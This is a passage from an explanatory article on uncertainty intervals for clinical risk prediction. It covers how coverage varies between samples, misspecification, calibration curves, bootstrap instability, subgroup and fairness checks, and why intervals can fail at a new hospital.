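The standard deviations in the table, 6 to 13 percentage points, are surprisingly large. Each simulated population had 10,000 patients, so if their hits and misses were independent, the standard deviation of coverage between runs would be only about 0.2 points.

All the intervals in a run come from the same fitted coefficients, so the hits are not independent. If the sample happens to contain unusually few deaths, the intercept is too low and the intervals of nearly all patients shift down together. If the coefficient for age is too large, the errors are concentrated among the oldest and youngest patients. In the extreme case, a model with an intercept and no predictors gives everyone the same interval, so coverage in any run is either 0% or 100%. Average coverage of 95% then means that 19 runs in 20 have complete coverage and one has none, so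 the standard deviation across runs is 22 percentage points.

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a mean of 95% with a standard deviation of 7 points implies many runs close to 100% and a few far below 95%. If the results followed a beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation, about one model in 20 would cover fewer than 80% of its patients. For the approximate ridge with 2.5 events per predictor, the same calculation gives about one model in seven.

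The 95% is the method's coverage over many development samples, but a developer has only one sample and one model. The outcomes in that sample can't be used to tell whether the model's intervals have lower coverage. This is much less of a problem for intervals for a measured outcome, such as length of stay, because most of their width allows for independent variation between patients.

### When the model has the wrong form

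In a third of the designs, the fitted model had fewer predictors than the true one. No choice of coefficients could then be expected to reproduce every true probability, so Sadatsafavi and Riley measured coverage against a different target, the pseudo-true risk. This is the risk that the best-fitting version of the model would give with unlimited data. If $p$ is a patient's true probability and $q$ is the model's, the best-fitting version has the smallest average value of

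$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $q=p$ and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. Sadatsafavi and Riley knew everyone's true probability in the simulated population, so they could find the best version by fitting the smaller model to those probabilities. Their coverage figures therefore show whether the intervals allowed for sampling error, but not how far the best version was from the true probabilities.

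Suppose a model records whether patients are older and whether they have low blood pressure, and the four possible groups are equally large. Each characteristic alone raises the risk of death slightly, but the combination is dangerous. The model includes both characteristics but no interaction between them, so in its predictions low blood pressure multiplies the odds of death by the same factor in older and younger patients.

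| Group | True risk | Pseudo-true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither characteristic | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Older only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Low blood pressure actually multiplies the odds by 1.4 in younger patients and by 4.9 in older ones. The model has to use the same factor for both, and the best fit is 3. Its average predicted risks for older patients and for patients with low blood pressure are correct, at 0.375, but its prediction for each combination of age and blood pressure is off by 0.05.

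With few patients, the credible intervals are wide enough to contain many of the true risks anyway. As the sample grows, they narrow around the pseudo-true risks. The following figures assume a weak prior and use large-sample approximations:

| Patients in development data | Typical interval with neither characteristic (true risk 0.15) | Coverage of true risk, all patients | Coverage of pseudo-true risk, all patients |
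|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05–0.18 | 82% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.07–0.15 | 64% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0.08–0.12 | 14% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.09–0.11 | 0% | 95% |

The model with 10,000 patients has the narrowest intervals, and they exclude almost every patient's true risk. A developer who saw only the last column would conclude that the intervals worked equally well at every sample size.

This behaviour extends beyond the example. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under general conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates near the version of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves that, for a class of models that includes logistic regression, the posterior approaches a bell curve in large samples even if the model is wrong. A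 narrow, bell-shaped posterior therefore does not show that the model's formula is right.

According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), misspecification can also make coverage of the pseudo-true risk arbitrarily far from the nominal level. Suppose a data error makes every patient appear ten times in the development data. The model treats the copies as independent patients, so its 95% intervals are about 3.2 times too narrow and contain the pseudo-true risk only about 46% of the time.

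### What a calibration curve adds

Outcomes from real patients can expose some of these errors if the developer groups the patients by predicted risk. Riley and colleagues explain how to do this with a calibration curve. The developer applies the finished model to patients in an evaluation dataset, plots each outcome (0 or 1) against the predicted risk, and draws a smooth curve through the points. The curve's height at 0.2 estimates the event rate among patients with a predicted risk of 0.2. A confidence band around the curve shows the sampling error in that estimate.

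Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. At a predicted risk of 0.8, the 95% band runs from 0.78 to 1.00. A doctor could tell a patient with this prediction that about 78 to 100 of every 100 people with the same estimated risk would have a recurrence. At a predicted risk of 0.2, the band runs from about 0.25 to 0.45, which excludes the prediction. Riley and colleagues say this could be chance or a sign that the model is miscalibrated in the new population.

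The width of the band depends on how many evaluation patients have similar predictions. A group of 87 patients with an event rate of 35% would have an interval about as wide as the one from 0.25 to 0.45. The band can also depend on how the developer smooths the curve. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) avoid this dependence by assuming only that the event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. Their bands have guaranteed coverage in samples of any size, and they can provide evidence that a model is well calibrated. For instance, if the whole band lies within 0.05 of the predictions, the developer can conclude that the model is calibrated to within 0.05. A standard test that finds no miscalibration may have had too few patients to detect it.

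A calibration curve would reveal the omitted interaction between age and blood pressure. With enough patients, the event rate would be 15% among those with a predicted risk of 0.10, 20% at 0.25 and 55% at 0.50. But the curve could miss a different interaction. Suppose a drug raises the risk of death from 0.25 to 0.35 in older patients and lowers it from 0.15 to 0.05 in younger ones, and half of each age group takes it. A model without the interaction estimates no drug effect. It predicts 0.30 for every older patient and 0.10 for every younger one, which are the event rates in those groups. The calibration curve is perfect, but every prediction is 0.05 away from the patient's true risk, and in a large sample nearly all the credible intervals would exclude that risk.

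Separate curves for patients who did and did not take the drug would expose the error. Riley and colleagues suggest drawing curves for subgroups defined by age, sex, ethnic group or other characteristics, but caution that the bands may be wide unless the dataset is very large.

The confidence band describes the average risk of everyone with the same prediction, so it also can't replace a patient's credible interval. Suppose two patients each have a predicted risk of 0.2. One has a common combination of characteristics and a credible interval of 0.18 to 0.22, while the other has a rare combination and an interval of 0.05 to 0.45. The confidence band is the same for both.

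### Bootstrap instability

A developer can check the width of a patient's interval more directly by estimating how much the prediction would change with a different development sample. Bootstrapping imitates new samples by drawing 500 patients at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The developer repeats the whole model-building process on hundreds or thousands of these samples and records the patient's predicted risk each time. The middle 95% of the predictions form an interval for that patient.

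Riley and colleagues obtained the intervals for their large-sample and small-sample heart attack models in this way, using 10,000 bootstrap models for each. They note that the method works for any type of model and can include the uncertainty from selecting predictors, which a calculation based only on the final predictors leaves out. A credible interval much narrower than the bootstrap interval may understate the sampling error, although an informative prior can also make it narrower.

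In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) tried to make neural networks more stable by penalizing predictions that differed from those of bootstrap models. On the GUSTO-I heart attack data, an ordinary network's predictions differed from the median bootstrap prediction by 0.059 on average, a large amount when only 7% of patients died. The penalty reduced this to 0.019 without substantially changing how well the network ranked patients. Some improvement was to be expected, because the penalty rewarded agreement with the same kind of model the researchers used as the benchmark.

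Their results also suggest that sampling was not the only source of disagreement. In simulated data, 6% of the ordinary network's predictions differed significantly from the bootstrap median, close to the 5% expected by chance. In GUSTO-I, 87% differed significantly. One network's predictions share its errors, so the percentage can be well above 5%, but an excess this large may mean that the ordinary network and the bootstrap networks differed systematically.

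Stable predictions can still be wrong. A model that gave every heart attack patient the average risk of 7% would be extremely stable. In the example with age and low blood pressure, someone with neither characteristic has a true risk of 0.15, but bootstrapping a sample of 10,000 patients would give an interval of about 0.09 to 0.11, because every bootstrap model would omit the same interaction.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much variation a check on sampling error can leave out. When they changed only the training sample for their ovarian cancer model, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. They then varied the modelling method, the definitions of the predictors, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training data as well. The average span with 10,000 training patients was then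 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. At a risk threshold of 0.1 for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient, compared with 1% when only the sample changed.

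## Average coverage and coverage for particular patients

Suppose a developer tests 95% posterior predictive intervals for length of stay and finds that they contain 95% of the actual stays. That figure is an average. The intervals could contain 97% of stays in nine tenths of patients and only 77% in the remaining tenth:

$$0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.77=0.95$$

In the smaller group, nearly one interval in four would miss, instead of one in 20.

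This happens easily when a developer gives every patient an interval of the same width. Suppose prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 days in routine patients and 5.4 days in the 10% of patients who have complications. An interval of ±6.5 days for everyone has the coverage in the example. To reach 95% in both groups, the developer would need ±5.9 days for routine patients and ±10.6 days for those with complications.

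The smaller a group is, the worse its coverage can be without affecting the average. In the worst case, every miss falls in one group:

| Group's share of patients | Lowest possible coverage in the group if the average is 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right 95% of the time overall but always wrong for patients under 25. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a less extreme hypothetical case, in which 95% of the patients at a skin clinic are white and 5% are Black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients would still meet a 90% target.

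### Intervals that use no patient information

A developer can reach 95% coverage without knowing anything about the new patient. With 500 past stays, the developer can give every new patient the interval from the 12th shortest stay to the 12th longest. If the patients are exchangeable, the next stay is equally likely to take any of 501 places in the ranking, and 477 of those are inside the interval, so the coverage is 477/501, or 95.2%.

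In a hypothetical rehabilitation ward, stays average 14 days. Patients' expected stays have a standard deviation of 4 days, and actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 3 days. Together these give a standard deviation of 5 days, so the middle 95% of all stays runs from 4.2 to 23.8 days. This interval contains 99.9% of stays for patients expected to stay 14 days, but only 73% for those expected to stay 22 days. A developer who could predict each patient's expected stay could use a narrower interval of ±5.9 days around it, which would cover 95% of stays for both kinds of patient.

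Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal prediction also reaches its target average coverage when the model fits the data extremely poorly, because large errors on held-out patients make the intervals wider. A report of 95% coverage should therefore include at least the average interval width, and preferably also the width and coverage of the interval that ignores all the predictors.

### Three levels of coverage

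If $C(X)$ is the predictive interval for a patient with characteristics $X$ and outcome $Y$, the developer could aim for any of these:

$$\text{marginal: } P\{Y\in C(X)\}\ge0.95$$

$$\text{group-wise: } P\{Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G\}\ge0.95 \text{ for each chosen group } G$$

$$\text{conditional: } P\{Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\}\ge0.95 \text{ for every } x$$

Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all patients. Group-wise coverage requires 95% coverage within each group, for example among women and among men. Conditional coverage requires it among patients who share every recorded characteristic, which is as close to the individual as a model can get. Barber and colleagues argue that patients would reasonably want this, since an accurate prediction for someone else doesn't help a patient who receives a wrong one.

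### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost all patients, except those whose exact characteristics have a positive probability of recurring.

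Suppose a method learns from 500 patients and then predicts the length of stay of a new patient whose exact characteristics none of them share. Suppose also that a second population is the same, except that people almost identical to this patient are equally likely to stay any length of time from 0 to 1,000 days. If such people are rare enough, a sample of 500 will almost never include one, so the method will almost always get the same data from both populations and return the same interval. To cover 95% of this patient's possible stays in the second population, the interval has to be at least 950 days long on average. The same argument works with a million days in place of 1,000, so no finite length is enough.

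A method can satisfy the guarantee by ignoring the data and, for each patient, returning an infinitely long interval with 95% probability and an empty one otherwise.

As with intervals for risk, assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes rules out the second population. Under that assumption, some methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows, but they do not guarantee it for any finite sample.

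Another option is to ask for less, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the 0.5% of patients they miss all belonged to one such group, its coverage would still be at least 95%. These intervals are wider, however. For the mpox patients' hospital stays, the middle 95% of the fitted distribution runs from about half a day to 32 days, while the middle 99.5% runs from 0.2 to 79 days.

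Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this. "Every group" includes arbitrary sets of patients who have nothing medically in common, and a finite sample cannot rule out that the misses are concentrated in one of them.

### Groups named in advance

The problem is manageable if the developer names a limited number of groups before seeing the results. The developer fits the model on some patients, then measures the size of its errors on $n$ other patients from one group. The developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, as the half-width of that group's intervals. The interval for a new patient from the same group then covers the patient's outcome with at least 95% probability, if the group's patients are exchangeable.

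With 19 patients, the position is 19, so the half-width is the largest error. With 18 patients, the position is still 19, but there are only 18 errors. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the largest error anyway gives coverage of $n/(n+1)$, which is 90% for nine patients and 80% for four.

Nineteen patients are the minimum. The guarantee is an average over all the samples of 19 that the developer might have drawn, and the actual sample may contain only small errors. About one time in seven, the resulting intervals will cover fewer than 90% of the group's future patients.

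Groups can also overlap. For an 80-year-old woman, the developer could calculate one interval from the errors among women and another from the errors among people over 75. Barber and colleagues use the widest of a patient's intervals, with a small adjustment, and prove that this guarantees coverage in every named group above a chosen size. The guarantee does not extend to women over 75 unless the developer names that combination too. Each additional split leaves fewer patients for estimating the interval's width.

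### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0)$$

For a 95% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 40, so each day by which the interval misses adds 40 days to the score.

On the rehabilitation ward, a patient expected to stay 14 days could receive either the narrow interval, 8.1 to 19.9 days, or the wide one, 4.2 to 23.8 days. If the patient stays 15 days, the scores equal the widths, 11.8 and 19.6. If the patient stays 21 days, the narrow interval misses by 1.1 days and scores 11.8 + 40 × 1.1 = 55.8, while the wide one still scores 19.6. Over all patients, the average score is 14.0 for intervals based on the expected stay and 23.4 for the interval that does not use it, although both have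 95% coverage.

The score also separates the two ways of setting widths for routine and complicated patients:

| Half-width | Coverage, routine | Coverage, complicated | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 days for everyone | 97% | 77% | 13.0 days | 16.6 |
| 5.9 days routine, 10.6 complicated | 95% | 95% | 12.7 days | 15.2 |

The overall difference is small because only a tenth of patients have complications. Among those patients, the average score falls from 37.1 to 25.3. Developers should therefore also calculate the score within each group. They should use it to compare different intervals for the same patients, because a higher score in one group than in another may only mean that the first group's outcomes are harder to predict.

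### How to check subgroups

The developer should choose the groups before calculating any coverage. Age, sex, ethnicity and disease severity are obvious candidates. Someone who searches through dozens of groups afterwards will almost certainly find one with poor coverage, even if the intervals are sound.

Some of the groups should be based on predicted uncertainty, because coverage can be too low among hard-to-predict patients who share no obvious characteristic. In the hospital-stay study, the conformal intervals met their 95% target overall but fell well short of it for the fifth of patients with the most uncertain predictions.

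Developers should count misses above and below the interval separately. If a model predicts stays that are 2 days too short on average for older patients, and the errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 3 days, intervals of ±5.9 days will cover 90% of stays in that group. About 9.8% of stays will be above the interval and 0.4% below it, instead of 2.5% on each side. This imbalance shows that the developer should correct the predictions rather than widen the intervals, which would hide the bias.

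Coverage estimates from small subgroups are imprecise. For 60 independent patients, the usual standard-error formula gives a 95% margin of about ±5.5 percentage points. An exact calculation is better because coverage can't exceed 100%. If true coverage is 95%, a subgroup of this size will have six or more misses, and therefore measured coverage of 90% or less, about 8% of the time.

Checking many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. If true coverage is 95%, the probability of seven or more misses among 60 patients is only 3%, but with 20 separate groups of this size, the probability that at least one has seven or more is 45%. A developer could divide the usual 5% error rate by 20 and raise an alarm only at ten misses. That rule would usually fail to detect a group with true coverage of 85%, where nine misses are expected. With groups this small, reducing false alarms means missing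 more serious failures, and the only real solution is to include more patients.

### Wider intervals for Black patients

*A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients* (Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues, 2023) compared how uncertain risk estimates were across ethnic groups. The study used the records of 8,439 patients at a US cancer centre to predict emergency visits and hospital admissions within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. In the test data, the median standard deviation of a patient's predicted risk was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients, 4.6 for Asian patients and 3.9 for White patients.

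Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the small number of Black patients (233 of 8,439). Black patients' higher risk probably also contributed. About 22% of them had an emergency visit or admission, compared with 14% of White patients, and uncertainty about a risk tends to grow as the risk approaches 50%. If the log-odds were equally uncertain in both groups, the difference in risk alone would make the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large for Black patients, compared with the actual ratio of about 1.7.

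Other groups in the study fit this explanation. Patients with stage IV cancer were the largest stage group, but their risk estimates were more uncertain than those of patients at earlier stages. Of the stage IV patients, 21% had an event. Patients with prostate cancer were one of the smaller groups, but their estimates were the least uncertain of any cancer type, and only 2% of these patients had an event.

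These results measure the width of the intervals, not their coverage. A wider interval can accurately reflect limited data, although Fanconi and colleagues believe that uncertainty should not differ by race. In the example with routine and complicated patients, intervals of the same width had different coverage in the two groups, and the developer had to vary the widths to correct this. Using the same width for everyone in the chemotherapy model could make the intervals for Black patients too narrow.

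Unequal width still matters, because a wide interval may not help much with a decision. Riley and colleagues recommend comparing uncertainty between groups as part of a fairness check, and warn that a model may not be useful for a group whose risk estimates are very uncertain. Developers can make this comparison while planning a study. For a breast cancer model with a planned sample of 920, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* predicts an average error in the risk estimates of 0.032 for premenopausal women, who made up 26% of the data, and 0.027 for postmenopausal women.

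Nobody can count how many of the chemotherapy intervals contained the true risk. The paper's 72% "coverage" is the share of patients the model could classify without human review. The best available substitute is a calibration check in each group, but a random fifth of the data would include only about 47 Black patients, so even their overall event rate would have a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points.

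### Coverage by ethnicity, missing data and severity

When the outcome is a measurement or a diagnosis, researchers can count how often the predictions cover it in each group. Felizzi (2026), in *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk*, used data on 1,381 US adults to predict HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, from physical activity, diet and other characteristics. The conformal intervals were designed for 90% coverage and had the same width for everyone on a logarithmic scale. In the 276 people held out for testing, coverage was 88.4% overall, but 71.9% for Mexican American participants and at least 87% in every other ethnic group.

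The percentages imply that the intervals contained the observed outcome for about 41 of 57 Mexican American participants, which gives a 95% confidence interval for coverage of roughly 59% to 82%. Felizzi checked seven groups defined by sex or ethnicity for each of three outcomes. Even allowing for these 21 comparisons, chance is unlikely to explain coverage this low. But the result comes from a single random split of the data, and another split could give a noticeably different number.

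Missing data can have a similar effect. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) tested sets of possible diagnoses for people who had Parkinson's disease, had atypical parkinsonism or were healthy, again with a 90% target. The sets included the correct answer in 90.7% of the 1,230 predictions for healthy people. Of these, 495 were based on the least complete records, and the sets included the correct answer in 81.0% of them, with a 95% interval of 75.9% to 85.7% that allows for repeated predictions about the same person. Coverage was 97.1% in the other 735.

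For people with Parkinson's disease, the sets based on the least complete records always included the correct diagnosis, so the failure was specific to healthy people. Another method in the study included "healthy" for all 495 predictions, but its sets for the least complete records had high coverage because they listed nearly every possible answer, an average of 2.97 out of three.

Zhong and colleagues carried out the broadest check. They forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease up to four years ahead in two cohorts, one of 400 people and one of 658. A visit counted as a hit only if every marker measured was inside its predicted range. For eight characteristics, they chose the highest-risk group before looking at the results. They then compared ranges calibrated on everyone with ranges calibrated separately for each group. The table gives results from the smaller cohort for one of their two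 forecasting models, with a 90% target:

| Group | Visits | Calibrated on everyone | Calibrated within the group | Within the group, with more data and a minimum width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| 12 years of education or less | 56 | 91.1% | 83.9% | 92.9% |
| Two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises Alzheimer's risk | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
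| More severe dementia (clinical rating above 4) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

Calibrating on all patients together gave the lowest coverage for people with severe dementia, whose markers were hard to predict. Collecting more patients in the same proportions would not help them, because the errors of healthier people would still mainly determine the width of the range. Calibrating each group separately should address this, but the smallest groups had too few patients to estimate a width. Zhong and colleagues fixed most of the shortfall by combining errors from several folds and making each group's range at least as wide as the one for all patients. For people with severe dementia, the corrected ranges were about twice as wide as those calibrated on all patients.

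The individual figures are uncertain. Coverage of 82.5% in 40 visits means seven misses, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. The averages over many groups are stronger evidence. With ranges calibrated on everyone, coverage in the groups defined by genetic risk or severity was on average 6.1 percentage points below target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). For groups defined by sex, age, education or race, the average shortfall was zero, but coverage varied among them. It was about 5 points low for people aged 80 or over, up to 9 points low for people with little education, and above target for other groups.

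The study's abstract says that ranges calibrated on everyone fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons. According to the detailed results, that figure counts comparisons in which either standard method fell short. Ranges calibrated on everyone fell short in 44% of comparisons, and separately calibrated ranges in 71%.

Combinations of risk factors had the lowest coverage. Among people with both severe dementia and at least one copy of APOE4, ranges calibrated on everyone contained all the markers at only 64% of visits, against the same 90% target. Calibrating by APOE4 status alone raised this to 73%, and calibrating on the exact combination raised it to 86%. But only about 12 visits were available to set the width of the ranges for that combination, too few for a reliable estimate.

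## Why coverage can fail at a new hospital

Sam's credible interval of 0.015 to 0.086 would be the same at any hospital, because the model does not use the hospital as a predictor. But people with Sam's characteristics may be more likely to survive at one hospital than at another. Conformal guarantees and checks on validation folds both depend on exchangeability, and patients from a new hospital are often not exchangeable with those in the development data. Whether the intervals remain valid depends on how the new hospital differs.

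### What can differ between hospitals

Suppose that a model is correct for the development population, meaning that its formula can reproduce every patient's true risk there. Six kinds of change could still affect its intervals:

| Change | Example | Do a correct model's intervals stay valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | More patients are over 80 | Yes, though they may be wide for kinds of patient who were rare in development |
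| Outcome rate | Fewer patients have the disease | Yes if the patient mix explains the difference, otherwise no |
| Relation between predictors and outcome | Low blood pressure is less dangerous | No |
| Measurement and coding | Blood pressure cuffs read 15 points higher | No, unless someone converts the readings |
| Treatment | A new drug halves the odds of death | No, unless the model accounts for the drug |
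| Time | The hospital is the same but ten years have passed | It depends which of the other five have changed |

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, define a change in patient mix as a change in the distribution of the predictors, $P(X)$, that leaves the probability of the outcome for given predictors, $P(Y\mid X)$, unchanged. A correct model of $P(Y\mid X)$ therefore still applies. But when data are limited, its estimates are most accurate for the kinds of patient who were common in development. Mild changes may matter little in practice. In simulations reported in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, a small shift in the average of one predictor had little effect on most models' performance.

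Coverage can fail for a misspecified model even if only the patient mix changes. In the earlier example of a drug that harms older patients and protects younger ones, a model without the interaction between age and the drug predicts a 30% risk of death for older patients and 10% for younger ones. Its calibration curve is perfect as long as half of each age group takes the drug. At a new hospital where everyone takes it, 35% of older patients and 5% of younger ones die, even though every patient has the same risk as an identical patient at the old hospitals. Narrow intervals around the predictions contain both age groups' death rates at the old hospitals but neither at the new one.

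Intervals for a measured outcome have a similar weakness if they are equally wide for everyone. The ±6.5-day intervals cover 97% of stays for routine patients and 77% for complicated ones, so they would cover only 87% of stays at a hospital where half of patients have complications.

### Outcome rates and changed relationships

A lower outcome rate at a new hospital may or may not invalidate a correct model's intervals. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, distinguishes prognosis, where patients' characteristics help to cause a later outcome, from diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. When a prognostic model is used on a different mix of patients, the risk for given characteristics can stay the same, in which case a correct model remains calibrated. In diagnosis, a different mix means that the disease is more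 or less common, but people who have it show the same symptoms as before, so a model that was correct now gives the wrong probabilities. If half of the development patients had the disease but only a fifth of new patients do, the odds of disease for every set of symptoms are a quarter of what they were, and a patient with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a true probability of 0.2.

It can be hard to tell why outcome rates differ between two groups of patients. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) trained models on 330 people with mild memory problems, 50.6% of whom went on to develop Alzheimer's disease. Among 411 people who enrolled in later phases of the same research programme, 17.8% did. The models still ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88, but the calibration slope was 2.06. The paper describes this as overconfidence, but by the usual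 definition, a slope above 1 means that predictions are too close together, not too extreme. The later participants may have had milder symptoms, or people with the same symptoms may have had a lower risk, and the outcome rate alone cannot show which.

Ranking statistics can't separate them either, as Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) show in *Model-Based ROC Curve*. Their example has one predictor, $X$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the true risk is $1/(1+e^{-X})$. A correct model has an AUC of 0.740. They then make two separate changes:

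- The new patients are more alike, so the standard deviation of $X$ falls from 1 to 0.5. The AUC drops to 0.641, but every predicted risk is still right.
- The patients are as varied as before, but the predictor matters half as much, so the true risk is $1/(1+e^{-X/2})$. The AUC also drops to 0.641, and now the predictions are wrong. A patient with $X=2$ has a predicted risk of 0.88 and a true risk of 0.73.

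A developer who saw only the lower AUC would not know whether the intervals still worked.

### Measurement, treatment and time

Changes in measurement are harder to notice because the data still look normal. Suppose each extra point of systolic blood pressure lowers the log-odds of death by 0.02. A cuff that reads 15 points too high then lowers a patient's predicted log-odds by 0.3, which turns a risk of 0.30 into 0.24, even if the formula is correct for true blood pressure. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in external data. It lists differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical workflows among the possible reasons, but does not establish how much each contributed.

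A model's predictions also assume that patients receive the same treatment as those in the development data. If a new drug halves the odds of death, a patient whose risk was 0.30 now has a risk of about 0.18. The old interval may still be sound for the old treatment, but a doctor using the new drug needs to know the risk under the new one.

Several of these changes can happen together over time. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, a study of psychiatric consultations for children and adolescents, a later group of patients came from a different mix of hospital departments and had different outcome rates. Elayan and colleagues found both kinds of change in Swedish heart attack records from 2009 to 2017. Only 351 of the 166,394 patients had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving hospital, so even a large registry contains few events for estimating how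 the risk has changed.

### How much coverage a shift removes

For a measured outcome with normally distributed errors, the loss is easy to calculate. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the new hospital's mean outcome and the model's prediction, in standard deviations of the posterior predictive distribution. If the spread is unchanged, a 95% interval covers

$$\Phi(1.96-\delta)-\Phi(-1.96-\delta)$$

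where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. On the rehabilitation ward, the interval was the expected stay plus or minus 5.9 days, with a standard deviation of 3 days. If patients at another hospital stay longer than predicted, the results are:

| Extra stay | Shift in standard deviations | Coverage | Stays above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 95% | 2.5% |
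| 1.5 days | 0.5 | 92% | 7% |
| 3 days | 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 6 days | 2 | 48% | 52% |

A shift of half a standard deviation lowers coverage by only three percentage points, which a developer with 100 patients would be unlikely to detect. Larger shifts lower coverage far more, and nearly all the misses fall on one side. Coverage also changes with spread, falling to 81% if stays vary 50% more than expected around a correct prediction and rising to almost 99% if they vary 20% less.

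Real hospitals can fall at either end of this range. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) used US intensive care records to study the logarithm of length of stay. Differences between hospitals made up only 2.9% of the variance in the full dataset. At that level, a hospital one standard deviation from the average would be shifted by about 0.17 standard deviations of its own patients' outcomes, and coverage would be 94.7%. Among the 20 hospitals that deviated most, differences between hospitals made up 57% of the variance, so the shift would be about 1.15 and coverage would fall to 79%. The researchers chose these hospitals because they were extreme, so the 79% figure does not apply to an average hospital. Both calculations ignore patients' characteristics. Good predictors could explain some of the differences between hospitals, but they also narrow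 the intervals, so a given difference in length of stay reduces coverage more.

### Why more data can make coverage worse

An interval for a risk is much more vulnerable than an interval for an outcome, because it contains no allowance for the variation between patients. Suppose that a patient's log-odds of death vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\tau=0.3$. For someone with a risk of 0.30 at an average hospital, the risk is then between 0.19 and 0.44 at 95% of hospitals. A developer with data from many hospitals estimates the average, with a posterior standard deviation of $s$. The gap between this estimate and the log-odds at a new hospital has a variance of $s^2+\tau^2$, but the interval's width reflects only $s$. Its coverage of the new hospital's risk is therefore

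$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\right)-1$$

Each row of the next table takes about four times as many development patients as the one above:

| Posterior SD of the log-odds | 95% credible interval | Coverage of the average hospital's risk | Coverage of a new hospital's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16–0.48 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.22–0.39 | 95% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.26–0.34 | 95% | 46% |
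| 0.05 | 0.28–0.32 | 95% | 25% |

The model and the software work correctly in this example. The intervals are valid for the average hospital, and adding patients makes them narrower. But hospitals still differ from one another as much as before, so the narrower intervals cover fewer hospitals. If all the development patients came from a single hospital, coverage in the third row would be even lower, at 35% instead of 46%, because that hospital would also differ from the average.

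Sam's interval is wide enough to cover much of this variation. It implies a posterior standard deviation of about 0.46, so it would contain the risk of a patient like Sam at about 90% of new hospitals. With all 40,830 patients in GUSTO-I instead of 500, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.05, and the interval would contain that risk at about 25% of new hospitals. The Dutch cardiovascular study, *Estimating uncertainty when providing individual cardiovascular risk predictions*, also found that its credible intervals narrowed as the development sample grew. A reader could easily mistake that narrowing for evidence that the predictions had become safer to use elsewhere.

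### Cancer forecasts in the Nordic countries

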